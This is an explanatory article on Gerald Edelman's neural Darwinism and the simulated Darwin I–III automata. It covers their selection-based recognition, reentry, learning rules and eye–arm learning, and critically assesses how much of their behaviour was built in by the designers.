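# Gerald Edelman's synthetic neural modeling and the early Darwin automata

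## The theory behind the Darwin automata

The Darwin automata are a series of simulated organisms that Gerald Edelman, George Reeke and Olaf Sporns ran on computers in the 1980s. Edelman (1929–2014), an American biologist, held that a brain starts out with an enormous variety of circuits and that experience selects among them, much as natural selection acts on the variety within a species. He called this the theory of neuronal group selection, or neural Darwinism, and rejected the idea that brains work by running programs. He and his colleagues built Darwin I, II and III to test whether a system that worked by selection could recognize patterns, sort objects, and learn to look and reach.

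Edelman worked in immunology before he studied the brain. He trained as a physician, took a doctorate at Rockefeller University, and in 1972 shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Rodney Porter for work on the chemical structure of antibodies, the proteins that recognize foreign molecules in the body. *Darwin's neuroscientist* (Seth, 2014), an obituary by Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who worked under him, says that Edelman then moved into embryology, where he discovered a class of proteins that make cells adhere to one another, before spending more than three decades on the brain. He first sketched the theory in 1978 and gave a full account in his 1987 book *Neural Darwinism*.

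### Selection in the immune system

The body can produce antibodies against foreign molecules (antigens) that neither it nor its ancestors ever encountered. For some time the accepted explanation was that the antigen gives the antibody its shape. Linus Pauling proposed in 1940 that the immune system makes a single type of antibody molecule, which takes a different form depending on the antigen it meets. Immunologists called this an instruction theory. In *Brains, computation, and selection*, an essay review of Edelman's book, Patton and Parisi (1989) report that they worked out what Edelman meant by "instructionism" in the brain only after finding the word in the immunological literature.

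Niels Jerne and Macfarlane Burnet proposed the opposite. In their theory, the body holds a great many cells, each committed to one kind of antibody before any antigen arrives. An antigen binds to the few cells whose antibody fits it. Those cells then divide, and their descendants produce large amounts of the same antibody. The antigen only selects which cells multiply and does not change the antibody they make.

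Edelman's work on the chemistry of antibodies helped to decide between the two accounts. If Pauling was right, antibodies could share one amino acid sequence and differ only in how they folded, whereas selection required the sequences to differ. In his Nobel lecture, *Antibody Structure and Molecular Immunology* (Edelman, 1972), Edelman described how his laboratory used proteins from the urine of patients with myeloma, a cancer of antibody-producing cells. These proteins were one of the two kinds of chain that make up an antibody, and their amino acid composition varied from one protein to the next, which strongly supported selection. In *Making up the Mind* (1993), the neurologist and essayist Oliver Sacks credited Edelman with being the first to demonstrate that selection occurs in the immune system, but in the lecture Edelman credited the theory to Jerne and Burnet and much of the evidence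 to other immunologists.

Edelman drew a general recipe from this work. In an interview recorded in 2005, *The sciences of recognition and population thinking*, he described it as a generator of diversity, followed by an encounter between the variants and an environment, and then "differential amplification" of the variants that do well. The variants are generated before the encounter, by a process that does not depend on what the environment will bring.

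### Variable brains in an unlabeled world

In *Neural Darwinism*, a review article with the same title as the earlier book, Edelman (1993) named two sets of observations that led him to apply the recipe to the brain. The first is that individual brains differ enormously. Members of a species share a general plan, but each brain is unique in its finest branches, where the fibers of one nerve cell meet those of another, even among identical twins. No machine built on current engineering principles would perform reliably with so much variation in its parts, yet animals with these variable brains develop the behavior typical of their species.

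The other set of observations concerns the information available to a newborn animal. Light and sound obey the laws of physics, but they do not arrive sorted into objects and events, or into kinds of object, so the animal must inherit or create its own criteria for dividing them up. As Patton and Parisi summarize Edelman's case, an animal may class the same object differently at different times, and for most categories no set of features fits every member and nothing else. Pigeons can still learn such categories without language. In Richard Herrnstein's experiments, pigeons that had seen a few photographs of fish responded correctly to large numbers of new ones.

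Edelman thought both points counted against the idea that the brain is a computer following instructions. A conventional computer needs exact wiring, because an instruction to send a signal to a certain place works only if that place exists. It also needs inputs whose meaning someone has fixed in advance. Edelman wrote that processors of information "must have information defined for them" beforehand, and nobody does this for an animal in an unlabeled world. Engineers deal with faulty parts by adding error correction. In another of the 2005 interviews, *The theory of neural Darwinism*, Edelman answered that a brain would need an unbelievably large number of corrections. He preferred to treat the differences between brains as raw material. In *Why I don't think the brain is a computer*, from the same series, he summarized Darwin's lesson as "Variation is not noise." He considered the difficulties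 for the computer view insurmountable, but Patton and Parisi, among others, disagreed.

### Development, experience and reentry

The theory has three mechanisms, the earliest of which Edelman called developmental selection. Genes constrain how a brain grows, so that a human embryo develops a human brain, but they do not specify each connection. Nerve cells divide, migrate, stick to their neighbors, send out fibers, withdraw some of them, and in many regions die in large numbers. Chance affects every step, and the activity of the growing cells also influences which connections survive. Each region of the brain ends up with many local circuits that are similar but not identical.

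Edelman called these circuits neuronal groups. Each is a set of strongly interconnected neurons that respond together, and in the theory, experience selects groups rather than single neurons. He put their typical size at hundreds to thousands of cells. As direct evidence for groups, he cited recordings that Charles Gray and Wolf Singer made in the visual cortex of cats. When a bar moved across the animal's view, single neurons and the summed electrical activity of the tissue around them oscillated in step, about 40 times a second, for as long as the bar was present. Edelman also argued for groups on grounds of reliability, since a group can lose a cell and keep working. He wrote that the theory should be discarded if its fundamental predictions failed, and that the central one was the existence of groups as targets of selection.

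A population of varied groups is called a repertoire, and the population formed during development is the primary repertoire. In one patch of visual cortex, for example, some groups might respond best to upright edges, others to slanted ones, and many to a range in between. Each network in the automata is such a population, so it is also called a repertoire. In *Categorization automata employing neuronal group selection with reentry*, a patent on one of these systems, Edelman and Reeke form groups in software simply by making connections between cells stronger within a group than between groups. Connections within a group typically have strengths between 0.5 and 1.0, in arbitrary units, and those between groups have strengths of about 0.3.

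Selection can work on a repertoire only if the repertoire is degenerate, meaning that it contains structurally different units that can do the same job, such as two different antibodies that bind the same virus. Redundancy, by contrast, means having identical copies, such as an aircraft's three identical flight computers. In the patent's neural example, one object excites three groups with overlapping ranges of response and leaves a fourth silent. Nobody designed any of the groups for that object, but the overlap makes it likely that at least one will respond. Exact copies of a single group would all fail to respond to the same objects. Edelman and Reeke acknowledged that degeneracy is somewhat wasteful but thought the flexibility justified it.

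Experiential selection begins once most of the anatomy is in place. It changes the strengths of synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, but largely preserves the layout of the connections. As the animal behaves, some populations of synapses strengthen and others weaken, and the groups of neurons these changes favor become more likely to respond when similar signals return, an effect called amplification. For example, if a striped object excites a group and the connections feeding that group then strengthen, the next striped object will excite it more readily. Edelman called the resulting collection of groups a secondary repertoire.

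In evolution, successful organisms leave more offspring, and in the immune system, successful cells divide, but a successful neuronal group makes no copies of itself. It gains influence through stronger connections, and it may also capture cells from neighboring groups. Edelman found support for this kind of competition in experiments on monkeys by Michael Merzenich and colleagues. After the researchers cut a nerve or repeatedly stimulated the skin, the borders between areas of the brain's map of the body surface moved. The new borders were sharp, no more than one or two cells wide, although the incoming fibers spread over much greater distances. Edelman argued that if neurons had switched from one area to another one at a time, cells from the two areas would have been intermixed at the borders. The experiments show that neighboring cells change together, but they do not establish that these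 cells are units of selection in his sense. An account of learning by local cooperation could also fit the data.

Neither kind of selection explains how the brain coordinates activity in its separate parts. The visual system alone contains many maps, areas in which neighboring cells respond to neighboring points of the visual field. Different maps specialize in color, movement or form, and anatomists have found no master map that combines their results. Yet a person sees a rolling red ball as a single object. To explain this, Edelman proposed a third mechanism, reentry, which is continuing two-way signaling between separate maps along many parallel connections. In Patton and Parisi's example, the flash and bang of a firecracker activate different regions of the brain. The active groups in the two regions exchange signals, and because they are active at the same moment, the connections between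 them strengthen. Later, activity in one region helps to call up the matching activity in the other. The smallest such arrangement, two maps joined by reentry, is called a classification couple and became the core of Darwin II.

Edelman, who had once thought of becoming a concert violinist, explained reentry with the example of a string quartet. In *Response to criticism of Neural Darwinism*, also from 2005, he imagined four stubborn players, each keeping to his own meter and melody, until someone connects every part of their bodies with fine threads. Each player's movements then tug at the others, and their playing gradually becomes more coordinated without a conductor. As biological evidence, Edelman cited a study by Andreas Engel and colleagues, who found that cells in the two halves of a cat's brain could oscillate in step when responding to similar stimuli. The correlation vanished when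 the researchers cut the fibers joining the two halves, so two-way connections can synchronize distant groups of cells. The experiment could not settle whether this kind of synchrony is what binds color to shape.

### Synthetic neural modeling

Edelman's theory has many interacting parts, which makes it hard to check by reasoning alone. In his view, perception depends on action. An animal moves its eyes or limbs, the movement changes what it senses, and the new sensations alter the connections that will govern its next movement. This loop involves large portions of the nervous system. Edelman and his colleagues therefore adopted a method they called synthetic neural modeling, in which they simulated a nervous system, a body and an environment together and studied the resulting behavior. The Neurosciences Institute, which Edelman founded in 1981, later summarized this reasoning in the slogan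 "the brain is embodied, and the body is embedded."

In the version that Edelman and Reeke patented, the program represents each cell *i* by a single number, *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*), its activity at time *t*. The *j*th input to cell *i* has a connection strength *c<sub>ij</sub>*, which is positive if the input excites the cell and negative if it inhibits it. Amplification is a rule for changing *c<sub>ij</sub>* according to the activity on both sides of the connection. On each cycle the program updates the environment, computes what the senses pick up, works out the new activity of every repertoire, and moves the eye and arm accordingly.

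Edelman preferred simulation to mathematical analysis alone because the behavior of a selective system depends on its history. The variants it started with and the order in which it encountered stimuli both matter, so two automata with the same design can behave differently. An equation for the average case would leave out these individual differences, which are essential to the theory. A simulation keeps them, and it lets the researcher inspect any cell or synapse while behavior develops, which nobody can do in an animal. Edelman described the automata as a test of the theory's self-consistency. A successful run shows that selection among varied groups is enough to produce a certain behavior under the simulated conditions, but it is not evidence that living brains produce the behavior in the same way.

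Edelman's claim that the automata were "not programmed" applies to their behavior, since every one of them was a computer program. The designers of Darwin III specified its body, the networks in its nervous system, the kinds of cell in each network, the connections between networks, and the rule by which connections change. They also specified its value system, a built-in network that responds to the good or bad results of an action and regulates how much recently active connections change. Edelman considered all this equivalent to what evolution gives an animal at birth. The designers did not specify how the eye should follow an object, which joints the arm should bend, or the categories into which objects should fall. One random number generator drove the objects in the environment, and a separate one drove the initial activity of the nervous system.

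The separation prevents one way of building the answer into the system, but not all of them, because the same people designed the networks and the objects presented to them. In the patent, for example, the designer chooses feature-detecting cells, such as cells for lines of a given orientation, to suit the objects that the automaton will have to sort. Edelman conceded in 1993 that such choices could have inadvertently biased the behavior of Darwin III, and gave that as one reason for moving on to a robot in a real environment.

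In *Synthetic neural modeling* (1990), Reeke, Sporns and Edelman presented the three simulated automata as successive steps. Work on the series had been published by 1982. According to the European Patent Office's record of *Categorization Automata Employing Neuronal Group Selection with Reentry* (1993), the original patent application, for an automaton with an eye and an arm like Darwin III's, dates from October 1989.

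| Automaton | Date | Input | Body | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin I | Early 1980s | Patterns | None | Recognize patterns; explore degeneracy and amplification |
| Darwin II | Early 1980s | Visual patterns, such as letters | None | Categorize, generalize and associate patterns by means of reentry |
| Darwin III | Late 1980s | Simulated moving objects, through vision, touch and the sense of joint position | One movable eye and a four-jointed arm with touch at its last joint; cannot move from its place | Follow objects with the eye, reach for and touch them, and sort them |

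## Recognizing and sorting objects, from Darwin I to Darwin III

A selective system can recognize a pattern only if its repertoire already contains something that responds to it. Edelman's group used Darwin I, the simplest of the automata, to study this requirement by itself. Patton and Parisi note that Edelman presented it as an abstract model of categorization, without direct reference to the nervous system.

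### Darwin I

A small calculation shows why degeneracy matters. The numbers are an illustration and not Darwin I's own parameters. Suppose that every pattern is a string of 16 binary digits, or bits, such as a four-by-four grid of black and white squares. There are 65,536 such patterns. A program generates 100 recognizers, each of which is also a random string of 16 bits, before any pattern arrives. A recognizer responds when at least 12 of its bits match those of the pattern. The number of strings that agree with a given pattern in 12, 13, 14, 15 or 16 places is

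1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1 = 2,517,

so each recognizer responds to the pattern with probability 2,517/65,536, or 3.8%. The chance that all 100 stay silent is about 2%. At least one therefore responds about 98% of the time, and on average about four do. If recognizers responded only to exact matches, the chance of any response would fall to 0.15%, and the program would need more than 250,000 recognizers to get back to 98%.

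The result depends on the threshold. If 8 matching bits were enough, each recognizer would respond to about 60% of all patterns, so its activity would reveal little about which pattern was present. If the threshold were 14, a pattern would get a response only about 19% of the time. A degenerate repertoire works when its recognizers are selective but still respond to some of the same patterns.

Now suppose the program doubles the output of every recognizer that responded. The same pattern will get a stronger response next time, and so will similar patterns, although nobody has labeled any of them. Of the recognizers that respond to one pattern, about 46% also respond to a pattern that differs from it in a single bit, compared with 3.8% for a pattern picked at random. But amplification cannot improve the match. A recognizer that agrees with a pattern in 12 places will still agree in 12 places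 after any number of doublings. Evolution gets past this limit by copying successful variants imperfectly, so that some copies turn out better than the original. Without such copying, how good the best match can be depends on how large and varied the repertoire was at the start.

Stepanik (2023), in *Unsupervised learning architecture based on neural Darwinism and Hopfield networks recognizes symbols*, adapted a design that Edelman and Reeke published in 1982 and tested it on the 26 letters of the alphabet, drawn on a four-by-four grid. Each neuronal group was a network of 16 simple neurons with random connections. Such a network can start in any pattern and switches its neurons on or off one at a time until it settles into a stable one. Groups that needed fewer switches were counted as responding more strongly. At the outset, about 15% of the letters were not stable patterns in any of the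 49,961 random groups, and half were stable in at most three. After repeated presentations, most of the groups had a letter as their stable pattern, and a second layer of 250 groups had learned almost all the letters.

This shows that a large random repertoire can work as a starting point for learning an alphabet. But in Stepanik's program, the groups that responded best also passed their connection strengths on to their neighbors, a form of copying that Edelman's theory does not include. The result is therefore not evidence that amplification alone would have been enough.

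Patton and Parisi thought Darwin I closely resembled a strategy that other computer scientists were already using. Yaser Abu-Mostafa and Demetri Psaltis had proposed that a computer should recognize a tree by comparing a picture with many stored images, since no short list of rules separates trees from everything else. But Abu-Mostafa and Psaltis built their collection from examples, whereas a selective system generates its recognizers before it meets any. Edelman and Reeke made the same distinction in their patent, contrasting their method with a model of vision that creates a new template whenever no stored one fits.

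### Darwin II

Bit-by-bit matching measures the similarity of real shapes poorly. If a letter moves one column to the right, many of its bits change, though a reader sees the same letter. Darwin II sampled each pattern in two different ways and linked the results. Its stimuli were printed characters on a two-dimensional array, which fed two parallel networks. Edelman and Reeke named the networks Darwin and Wallace, after the two naturalists who proposed natural selection. Each element in the networks represented a neuronal group rather than a single cell.

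The first level of the Darwin network is an array of detectors for line segments with a particular slant or bend. When the network is shown a capital A, the left stroke excites detectors for one slant, the right stroke excites detectors for another, and the crossbar excites detectors for horizontal lines. The combined response is specific to an A with those proportions. The first level of the Wallace network responds to the continuity of the strokes and how they connect across the figure. A wider A excites different line detectors in Darwin, whose response is therefore too specific to group the two letters together. The strokes of the wider A still connect in the same way, so Wallace's response changes much less and is too general to tell the letters apart.

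Reentrant connections join Darwin and Wallace into a classification couple, which works without using the letters' names. When an A excites groups in both networks at the same time, the connections between those groups strengthen. Other As excite many of the same groups in Wallace, and this shared response puts them in one class. The system generalizes because an A in an unfamiliar style also excites groups in Wallace that responded to earlier As, and the strengthened connections carry that activity back to groups in Darwin that those As selected. The same connections allow association, because one A can revive part of Darwin's response to a different A if both have excited the same groups in Wallace.

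Patton and Parisi concluded that Edelman had presented evidence of a limited ability to form categories of letters and to generalize from them. The choice of stimuli is one reason to take "limited" seriously, since letters consist of lines, bends and junctions, and the designers gave the two networks detectors for lines, bends and continuity. Darwin II's ability fell far short of that of Herrnstein's pigeons, which learned to pick out fish in photographs. Patton and Parisi also objected to the claim that a feature detector coupled to a feature correlator is sufficient for recognizing patterns, arguing that it is about the task rather than the brain. They thought Edelman was working toward a computational theory of categorization without realizing it.

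### How a cell in Darwin III responds

Darwin II could not act on what it sensed. In Darwin III, the second half of the classification couple gets its input from a moving arm that feels its way around the object. The designers also modeled individual cells instead of using single elements to represent groups. Edelman and Reeke report that the version in their patent has 5,747 cells of 62 types and 153,252 connections, or about 27 per cell. That total seems inconsistent with the patent's own list of networks, which adds up to more than 7,000 cells. The program ran on a supercomputer.

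On each cycle, the program computes the output of every cell *i* from the activity of the cells that connect to it:

*s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) = (*A* + *G* + *M*) · φ(*I*) · φ(*D*) + *N* + *W*

*A* is the input from individually specified connections. For each connection, the program takes the amount by which the sending cell's activity exceeds a threshold, multiplies it by the connection strength *c<sub>ij</sub>*, and adds up the results. *G* is the mostly inhibitory input from rings of cells surrounding a given position, and *M* depends on the total activity of a whole network. *I* is shunting inhibition, a powerful form of inhibition that multiplies the excitation instead of being subtracted from it. *D* is depression, a fatigue term that builds up while the cell is active. *N* is random noise, and *W* is a fraction of the cell's previous output, which makes its activity fade gradually.

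The function φ(*x*) = 1 − 2*x*² + *x*⁴ equals 1 when *x* is 0 and falls to 0 when *x* is 1. Suppose, with invented values, that a cell's inputs add up to 0.8, *I* is 0.5, *D* and *N* are 0, and *W* is 0.1. Then φ(*I*) is about 0.56, and the output is 0.8 × 0.56 + 0.1, or about 0.55. If *I* rises to 0.7, the product drops from about 0.45 to 0.21. The program ignores the product when it is below the cell's firing threshold, so with a threshold of 0.35, only the fading 0.1 would remain.

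Each class of connection also has its own threshold. By setting these thresholds, the designers could make a cell that fires only when two different classes of input are active together, like an AND gate in electronics. Darwin III depends on such cells to sort objects.

### How Darwin III sorts an object

The sequence begins once the eye has centered an object and the arm has reached it. The image passes through cells that respond to spots of light or darkness and arrives at a 14-by-14 grid of line detectors. Each position has four detectors, one each for vertical lines, horizontal lines and the two diagonals. Another network, which Edelman and Reeke call R<sub>2</sub>, receives connections from wide, overlapping areas of the grid. Its cells respond to combinations of features, such as the parallel lines of a striped surface, but do not preserve the exact position of each line.

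Meanwhile the arm explores the object. When the touch sensors at its tip make contact, the arm straightens and every joint except the shoulder locks. Spontaneous activity in the motor cells then moves the tip in random directions. Four networks detect edges from differences in pressure across the sensors and bias the movement to run parallel to the edge. If the pressure drops because the tip is leaving the object, another network inhibits the current direction and strengthens the opposite one. As a result, the tip follows the object's outline, whatever its shape.

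Cells that receive signals from the shoulder joint turn this movement into a measure of texture. Some respond at once and others after a short delay, so comparing the two shows whether the arm has just changed direction. "Smooth" cells fire when the direction stays the same, and "bumpy" cells fire when it keeps changing. Both types feed a network called R<sub>M</sub>, which responds to combinations of smooth and bumpy stretches. When cells in R<sub>M</sub> are active, their thresholds drop for a while, which leaves a temporary record of what the arm has felt.

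The automaton then has to stop tracing. A separate set of cells responds once to each smooth or bumpy feature and then goes silent for a long period, even if the arm meets the same feature again. While the arm is meeting new features, some of these cells are active and suppress a trigger cell. When the arm has met nothing new for some time, the suppression ends and the trigger cell fires.

The trigger re-excites the cells in R<sub>2</sub> and R<sub>M</sub> that were active during the examination. Each network contains output cells that fire only if they receive the trigger signal, input from their own network, and reentrant input from the other. Edelman and Reeke describe this joint activity as the decisive step in categorization. It excites cells that require input from both networks, and the appropriate combination sets off a circuit of 12 cells that excite one another in turn. The circuit's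 oscillating output makes the arm swat the object away. In the version they describe, this happens when the object is both striped and bumpy.

Edelman and his colleagues preferred reentry to sending vision and touch straight into one common network, because with reentry each sense keeps its own response and can still tell apart objects that the other cannot. The same scheme could join more than two networks, such as separate ones for texture, color and direction of motion.

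Edelman reported a test in which Darwin III examined 55 objects of various shapes eight times each, and the experimenters counted how often it swatted each one by flailing its arm. An automaton that swatted at random half the time would have swatted about 71% of the objects three, four or five times. Darwin III's responses instead separated the striped, bumpy objects from those that were smooth or lacked stripes. It could therefore combine sight and touch fairly consistently across different shapes. The result does not show how much reentry contributed, because the cells that lead to the swat already require input from both networks. A simpler circuit that added the two signals and applied a threshold might have separated the objects in the same way.

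### How far the categories were built in

Edelman maintained that the sorting was "not driven by an explicit program." This is correct in a narrow sense. The program contained no template for any of the 55 objects and no labels to learn from, and nobody specified the arm's path around each one. The networks also had variation in their wiring, since each feature-combining cell in R<sub>2</sub> received 32 connections of random strength from random places in the grid of line detectors, in addition to 25 in a fixed arrangement.

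But the designers had supplied most of what the task required. They set the line detectors' connections from a fixed table of values, and those detectors made stripes easy to register. They wired the smooth and bumpy cells to measure exactly the tactile property that separated the objects. They also built in the straightened posture, the tendency to follow edges, the trigger that ends the examination, the requirement that both senses agree, and the swatting reflex. Edelman and Reeke explained that they locked the joints to reduce the burden of training and that a real robot would have to learn to trace an outline in the same way it learned to reach.

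Experience only had to link certain combinations of visual and tactile activity to the response. Edelman and Reeke wrote that a value system could tune the output cells to one category or another, and that the automaton could be trained to reject other kinds of object. Two copies that sorted the same 55 objects differently after different training would have been much better evidence of learned categories than a single division that the wiring already favored.

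The simple environment also made Darwin III's task easier. Edelman's theory starts from the premise that the world does not come divided into objects, yet the standard version of Darwin III was not designed for scenes in which objects overlap. For those scenes, Edelman and Reeke described an alternative visual system with separate areas for the orientation of lines, their motion, and the boundaries where one object hides another. Reentrant connections let the areas fill in hidden edges and cancel any filled-in edge that crosses a real one. This system had 222,208 cells and 8,521,728 connections. It was nearly 40 times as large as the entire standard automaton, which suggests how much processing the simple scenes had made unnecessary.

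Edelman admitted in 1993 that design choices could have biased the behavior. This concern applies especially to the sorting test, because the stimuli differed in exactly the properties the networks could detect. He also considered Darwin III's world too simple and specialized for its behavior to be readily compared with that of laboratory animals. That was another reason for building its successor, Darwin IV, which controlled a robot among real objects.

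## How Darwin III learned to look and reach

Before Darwin III could sort an object, it had to learn to center the object with its eye and reach it with its arm. The designers supplied the muscles, the maps of the visual field and the pathways between them, but gave many of the connections random strengths, so at first the eye turned toward or away from an object by chance. A single learning rule, regulated by the value system, made the eye and arm movements useful.

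### The learning rule

Edelman and Reeke give the following rule for the connection from cell *j* to cell *i*:

*c<sub>ij</sub>*(*t* + 1) = *c<sub>ij</sub>*(*t*) + δ · φ(*c<sub>ij</sub>*) · (⟨*s<sub>i</sub>*⟩ − Θ<sub>I</sub>) · (*m<sub>ij</sub>* − Θ<sub>J</sub>) · (*v* − Θ<sub>V</sub>) · *R*

- *c<sub>ij</sub>* is the strength of the connection.
- δ sets the overall rate of change.
- φ is the same function that appears in the cell's response. Here it makes a connection change less and less as its strength approaches 1.
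- ⟨*s<sub>i</sub>*⟩ is a running average of the receiving cell's activity.
- *m<sub>ij</sub>* is a trace of the connection's own recent activity. It builds up while the sending cell is active and then decays.
- *v* is the signal from the value network.
- Θ<sub>I</sub>, Θ<sub>J</sub> and Θ<sub>V</sub> are the thresholds from which the rule measures these last three quantities.
- *R*, the rule selector, is +1, 0 or −1.

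Each of the three differences in brackets can be positive or negative, which makes eight combinations of signs. The designers choose *R* separately for each combination, so there are 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, possible rules. In the usual setting, *R* is +1 when value is above its threshold and at least one of the two cells has been active. A connection then strengthens if both cells have been active and weakens if only one has.

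As an example with invented numbers, suppose δ is 0.1, the receiving cell's activity is 0.5 above its threshold, the trace is 0.4 above its own, and *R* is +1. The connection is very weak, so φ is close to 1. If the action turns out well and the value term is 0.6, the connection changes by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = +0.012. If the action makes matters worse and the value term is −0.2, the change is −0.004. The designers allowed such weakening in the connections that guide the arm.

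In Darwin III, a value term makes the change in a connection's strength depend on an event elsewhere in the network, such as light arriving at the center of the eye. The rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 has no such term. It strengthens a connection when the cells on both sides of it are active together, so a movement that lost sight of an object would strengthen its connections as much as one that found it.

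That event usually comes late. By the time an eye movement has ended, the cells that started it may have fallen silent, and a rule that used only their present activity would have nothing to credit. The trace solves this problem. On each cycle the program computes

*m<sub>ij</sub>*(*t*) = *m<sub>ij</sub>*(*t* − 1) + *u<sub>M</sub>* · *s<sub>j</sub>* − min(*T<sub>M</sub>* · *m<sub>ij</sub>*(*t* − 1), *T<sub>M</sub>*°)

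where *u<sub>M</sub>* is the rate at which activity in the sending cell builds up the trace, *T<sub>M</sub>* is the fraction that decays per cycle, and *T<sub>M</sub>*° is the most that can decay in one cycle. Suppose, again with invented values, that a burst of activity leaves a trace of 0.8, that a fifth of it decays on each cycle, and that the threshold is 0.3. After four cycles the trace is 0.33, and a rise in value can still strengthen the connection. After five it is 0.26, and the chance has passed. The average ⟨*s<sub>i</sub>*⟩ does the same for the receiving cell. It equals *d* · *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) + (1 − *d*) · ⟨*s<sub>i</sub>*(*t* − 1)⟩, so a small *d* gives past activity more weight. (The patent has *d* − 1 here, apparently a misprint.)

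Edelman and Reeke write that these two quantities allow the program to change the connections that helped to cause a successful action. But the trace marks every recently active connection, whether or not it contributed. The program can separate the two kinds only through repetition, because a connection that plays no part in success will be active about as often before bad results as before good ones.

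To compute *v*, the program also takes the change in a value network's response since the previous time step, multiplies it by a constant, and smooths the result over a short period. The signal is therefore positive while things are improving and negative while they are getting worse, and it fades when nothing changes.

### Following objects with the eye

The eye's circuit begins with a 29-by-29 map of the visual field. This map feeds a 16-by-16 network modeled on the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that directs eye movements. The network's cells inhibit one another so strongly that only one object at a time can drive the eye, and objects near the center of view have an advantage. The last stage has 36 motor cells, nine each for moving the eye right, left, up and down, and cells for opposite directions inhibit each other.

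Every motor cell receives a connection of random strength from each of the 256 excitatory cells in the collicular network. Experience has to adjust these 9,216 connections, because before training nothing ensures that an object on the left will excite the motor cells for "left" more than those for "right".

The value network for the eye has 121 cells and encodes a value that Edelman summarized as "seeing is better than not seeing." Each cell receives one connection from a map of the entire visual field and further connections from the field's central 15% and central 3%. Light at the very center reaches the network by all three routes and light near the edge by only one, so the network responds more strongly as an object approaches the center of view.

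Suppose an object appears on the left and the eye happens to move left. More light falls on the center, and the value network responds more strongly. The connections between the active collicular cells and the "left" motor cells then strengthen, because their traces have not yet decayed. The eye is now more likely to move left when another object appears in that position. If the eye moves right instead, the object shifts toward the edge and those connections are not strengthened in this way.

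Edelman reported that after the automaton had been exposed to randomly moving objects, its eye would jump to any object and follow it with fine movements. He gave no scores, such as the share of time that an object stayed near the center of its view, so it is hard to say how good the tracking was or how quickly it improved.

The designers built in the maps, the competition between objects and the four directions of movement. Darwin III learned from experience which direction to pair with each position. A table of these pairings entered by an engineer would have worked only for the eye it was made for. Edelman and Reeke listed adaptability to sensors and limbs with different mechanical properties as one advantage of their method. Under their rule, if the eye's left and right muscles were swapped, Darwin III should learn the opposite pairing without any change to the program.

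### Bernstein's problem

Reaching is harder than looking because the arm has more joints than it needs. For an arm that moves in a plane, with segments of length *L*<sub>1</sub> to *L*<sub>4</sub> and joint angles θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>4</sub>, the position of the tip is

*x* = *L*<sub>1</sub> cos θ<sub>1</sub> + *L*<sub>2</sub> cos(θ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub>) + … + *L*<sub>4</sub> cos(θ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub> + θ<sub>3</sub> + θ<sub>4</sub>)

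and *y* is the same sum with sines. Given the angles, anyone can calculate the position. Going the other way means solving two equations for four unknowns.

Even an arm with only two joints can reach some points in more than one way. If both segments have length 1, the arm can reach the point (1, 1) with angles of 0° and 90° or with angles of 90° and −90°, depending on which way the elbow bends. Saxon (1991), in *Simulating Sensorimotor Systems with Cortical Topology*, a thesis that compared several systems linking an eye to an arm, noted that a third joint can make the number of solutions infinite. Nikolai Bernstein, a Soviet physiologist, asked how a nervous system produces quick and accurate movements despite having so many options. The problem is harder for a person reaching for a cup, who has to coordinate many muscles as well as joints.

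A robot engineer would usually solve the equations with a model of the arm's geometry and add a condition to pick one solution. Sporns and Edelman proposed that the nervous system does not need this calculation. It starts with a repertoire of varied movements, tries them, and strengthens those that bring the hand closer to its target. Having many solutions, another case of degeneracy, is then an advantage because the system needs to find only one gesture that works.

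### Reaching for objects

In Darwin III, a network modeled on the motor cortex produces the gestures. It has separate cells for bending and straightening each joint, and noise in these cells is enough to start a movement. The network also receives visual signals about the object's position and signals about the angle of each joint. Connections within the network carry excitation from one joint level to the next and inhibition in the opposite direction, so the joints are not completely independent even before training. Saxon interpreted this arrangement as a built-in progression from gross to fine movement, with activity spreading outward along the arm.

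The value network for reaching has 256 cells, each of which fires only if it receives input from both a region of a map of hand position and a region of a map of objects. Each region is more than half as wide as its map. As the hand approaches the object, more cells receive both inputs and the network's response increases. Because the response can rise and fall during the approach, learning does not depend on the hand touching the object by chance. The connections that led from the positions of the object and joints to the current gesture strengthen when the response rises and weaken when it falls.

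A circuit modeled on the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, then filters the gestures. It acts on a relay between the motor network and the arm:

1. A set of 288 "granule" cells responds to combinations of arm posture and object position. These cells have connections to 192 "Purkinje" cells, which inhibit the relay, but the connections are too weak at first to make the Purkinje cells fire.
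2. When a gesture brings the hand closer, the rise in value allows a third set of cells to fire, and these excite the Purkinje cells. The connections from the active granule cells strengthen as a result.
3. The connections from the Purkinje cells to the relay change as well. They become less inhibitory toward relay cells that were active at the same time, which carried the successful gesture, and more inhibitory toward relay cells that were silent.
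4. After enough repetitions, the granule cells can fire the Purkinje cells unaided. When the arm and an object are again in a similar arrangement, the circuit blocks unhelpful gestures before they start and lets the useful one through.

Edelman published plots of the arm's path before and after training. The arm's tip always started from the same point, and the target was a square area some distance away. Before training, the paths went in many directions. After training, they headed for the target. Edelman wrote that the arm's success in touching objects increased with each selection of movements.

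Amplification could improve a gesture over time in Darwin III, whereas in Darwin I it could not improve a recognizer's match. Strengthening a connection to the motor cells changes the movement itself, and noise adds small variations to the new movement. Darwin III therefore adjusts its arm movements gradually, as other neural networks that learn by trial and error do, rather than simply choosing from a fixed list.

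The plots don't show how well the arm reached from other starting points. Saxon called Darwin III's behavior the most extensive yet seen in a system of this kind. He also noted that its vision registered the position of the hand but not of the rest of the arm, and that nobody had considered how it might avoid obstacles. An arm that must avoid obstacles has fewer acceptable postures, which makes Bernstein's problem harder.

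The proposal remains a possible account of human development. In a chapter on how infants learn to reach, Schoner (2019) cited Sporns and Edelman and wrote that little was known about how children solve the problem.

### Removing the value networks

Edelman reported that when the researchers removed the value networks, the automata showed "no convergent behavior," meaning that the eye and the arm did not settle into any consistent way of acting. Although the designers had built in a great deal, this result shows that the wiring and reflexes could not produce tracking and reaching by themselves.

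Darwin III's failure to learn without a value network is limited evidence for the theory. In the usual setting of the learning rule, a connection under the control of value strengthens only when the value signal, *v*, is above its threshold. Without a value network, *v* never reaches that threshold, so the failure follows almost directly from the equation, and Edelman introduced the result with the words "as expected." Any system that learns from reward would also fail without its reward signal. A stricter test would have kept a value signal of the same size and frequency but delivered it at random times, to find out whether learning depended on its timing.

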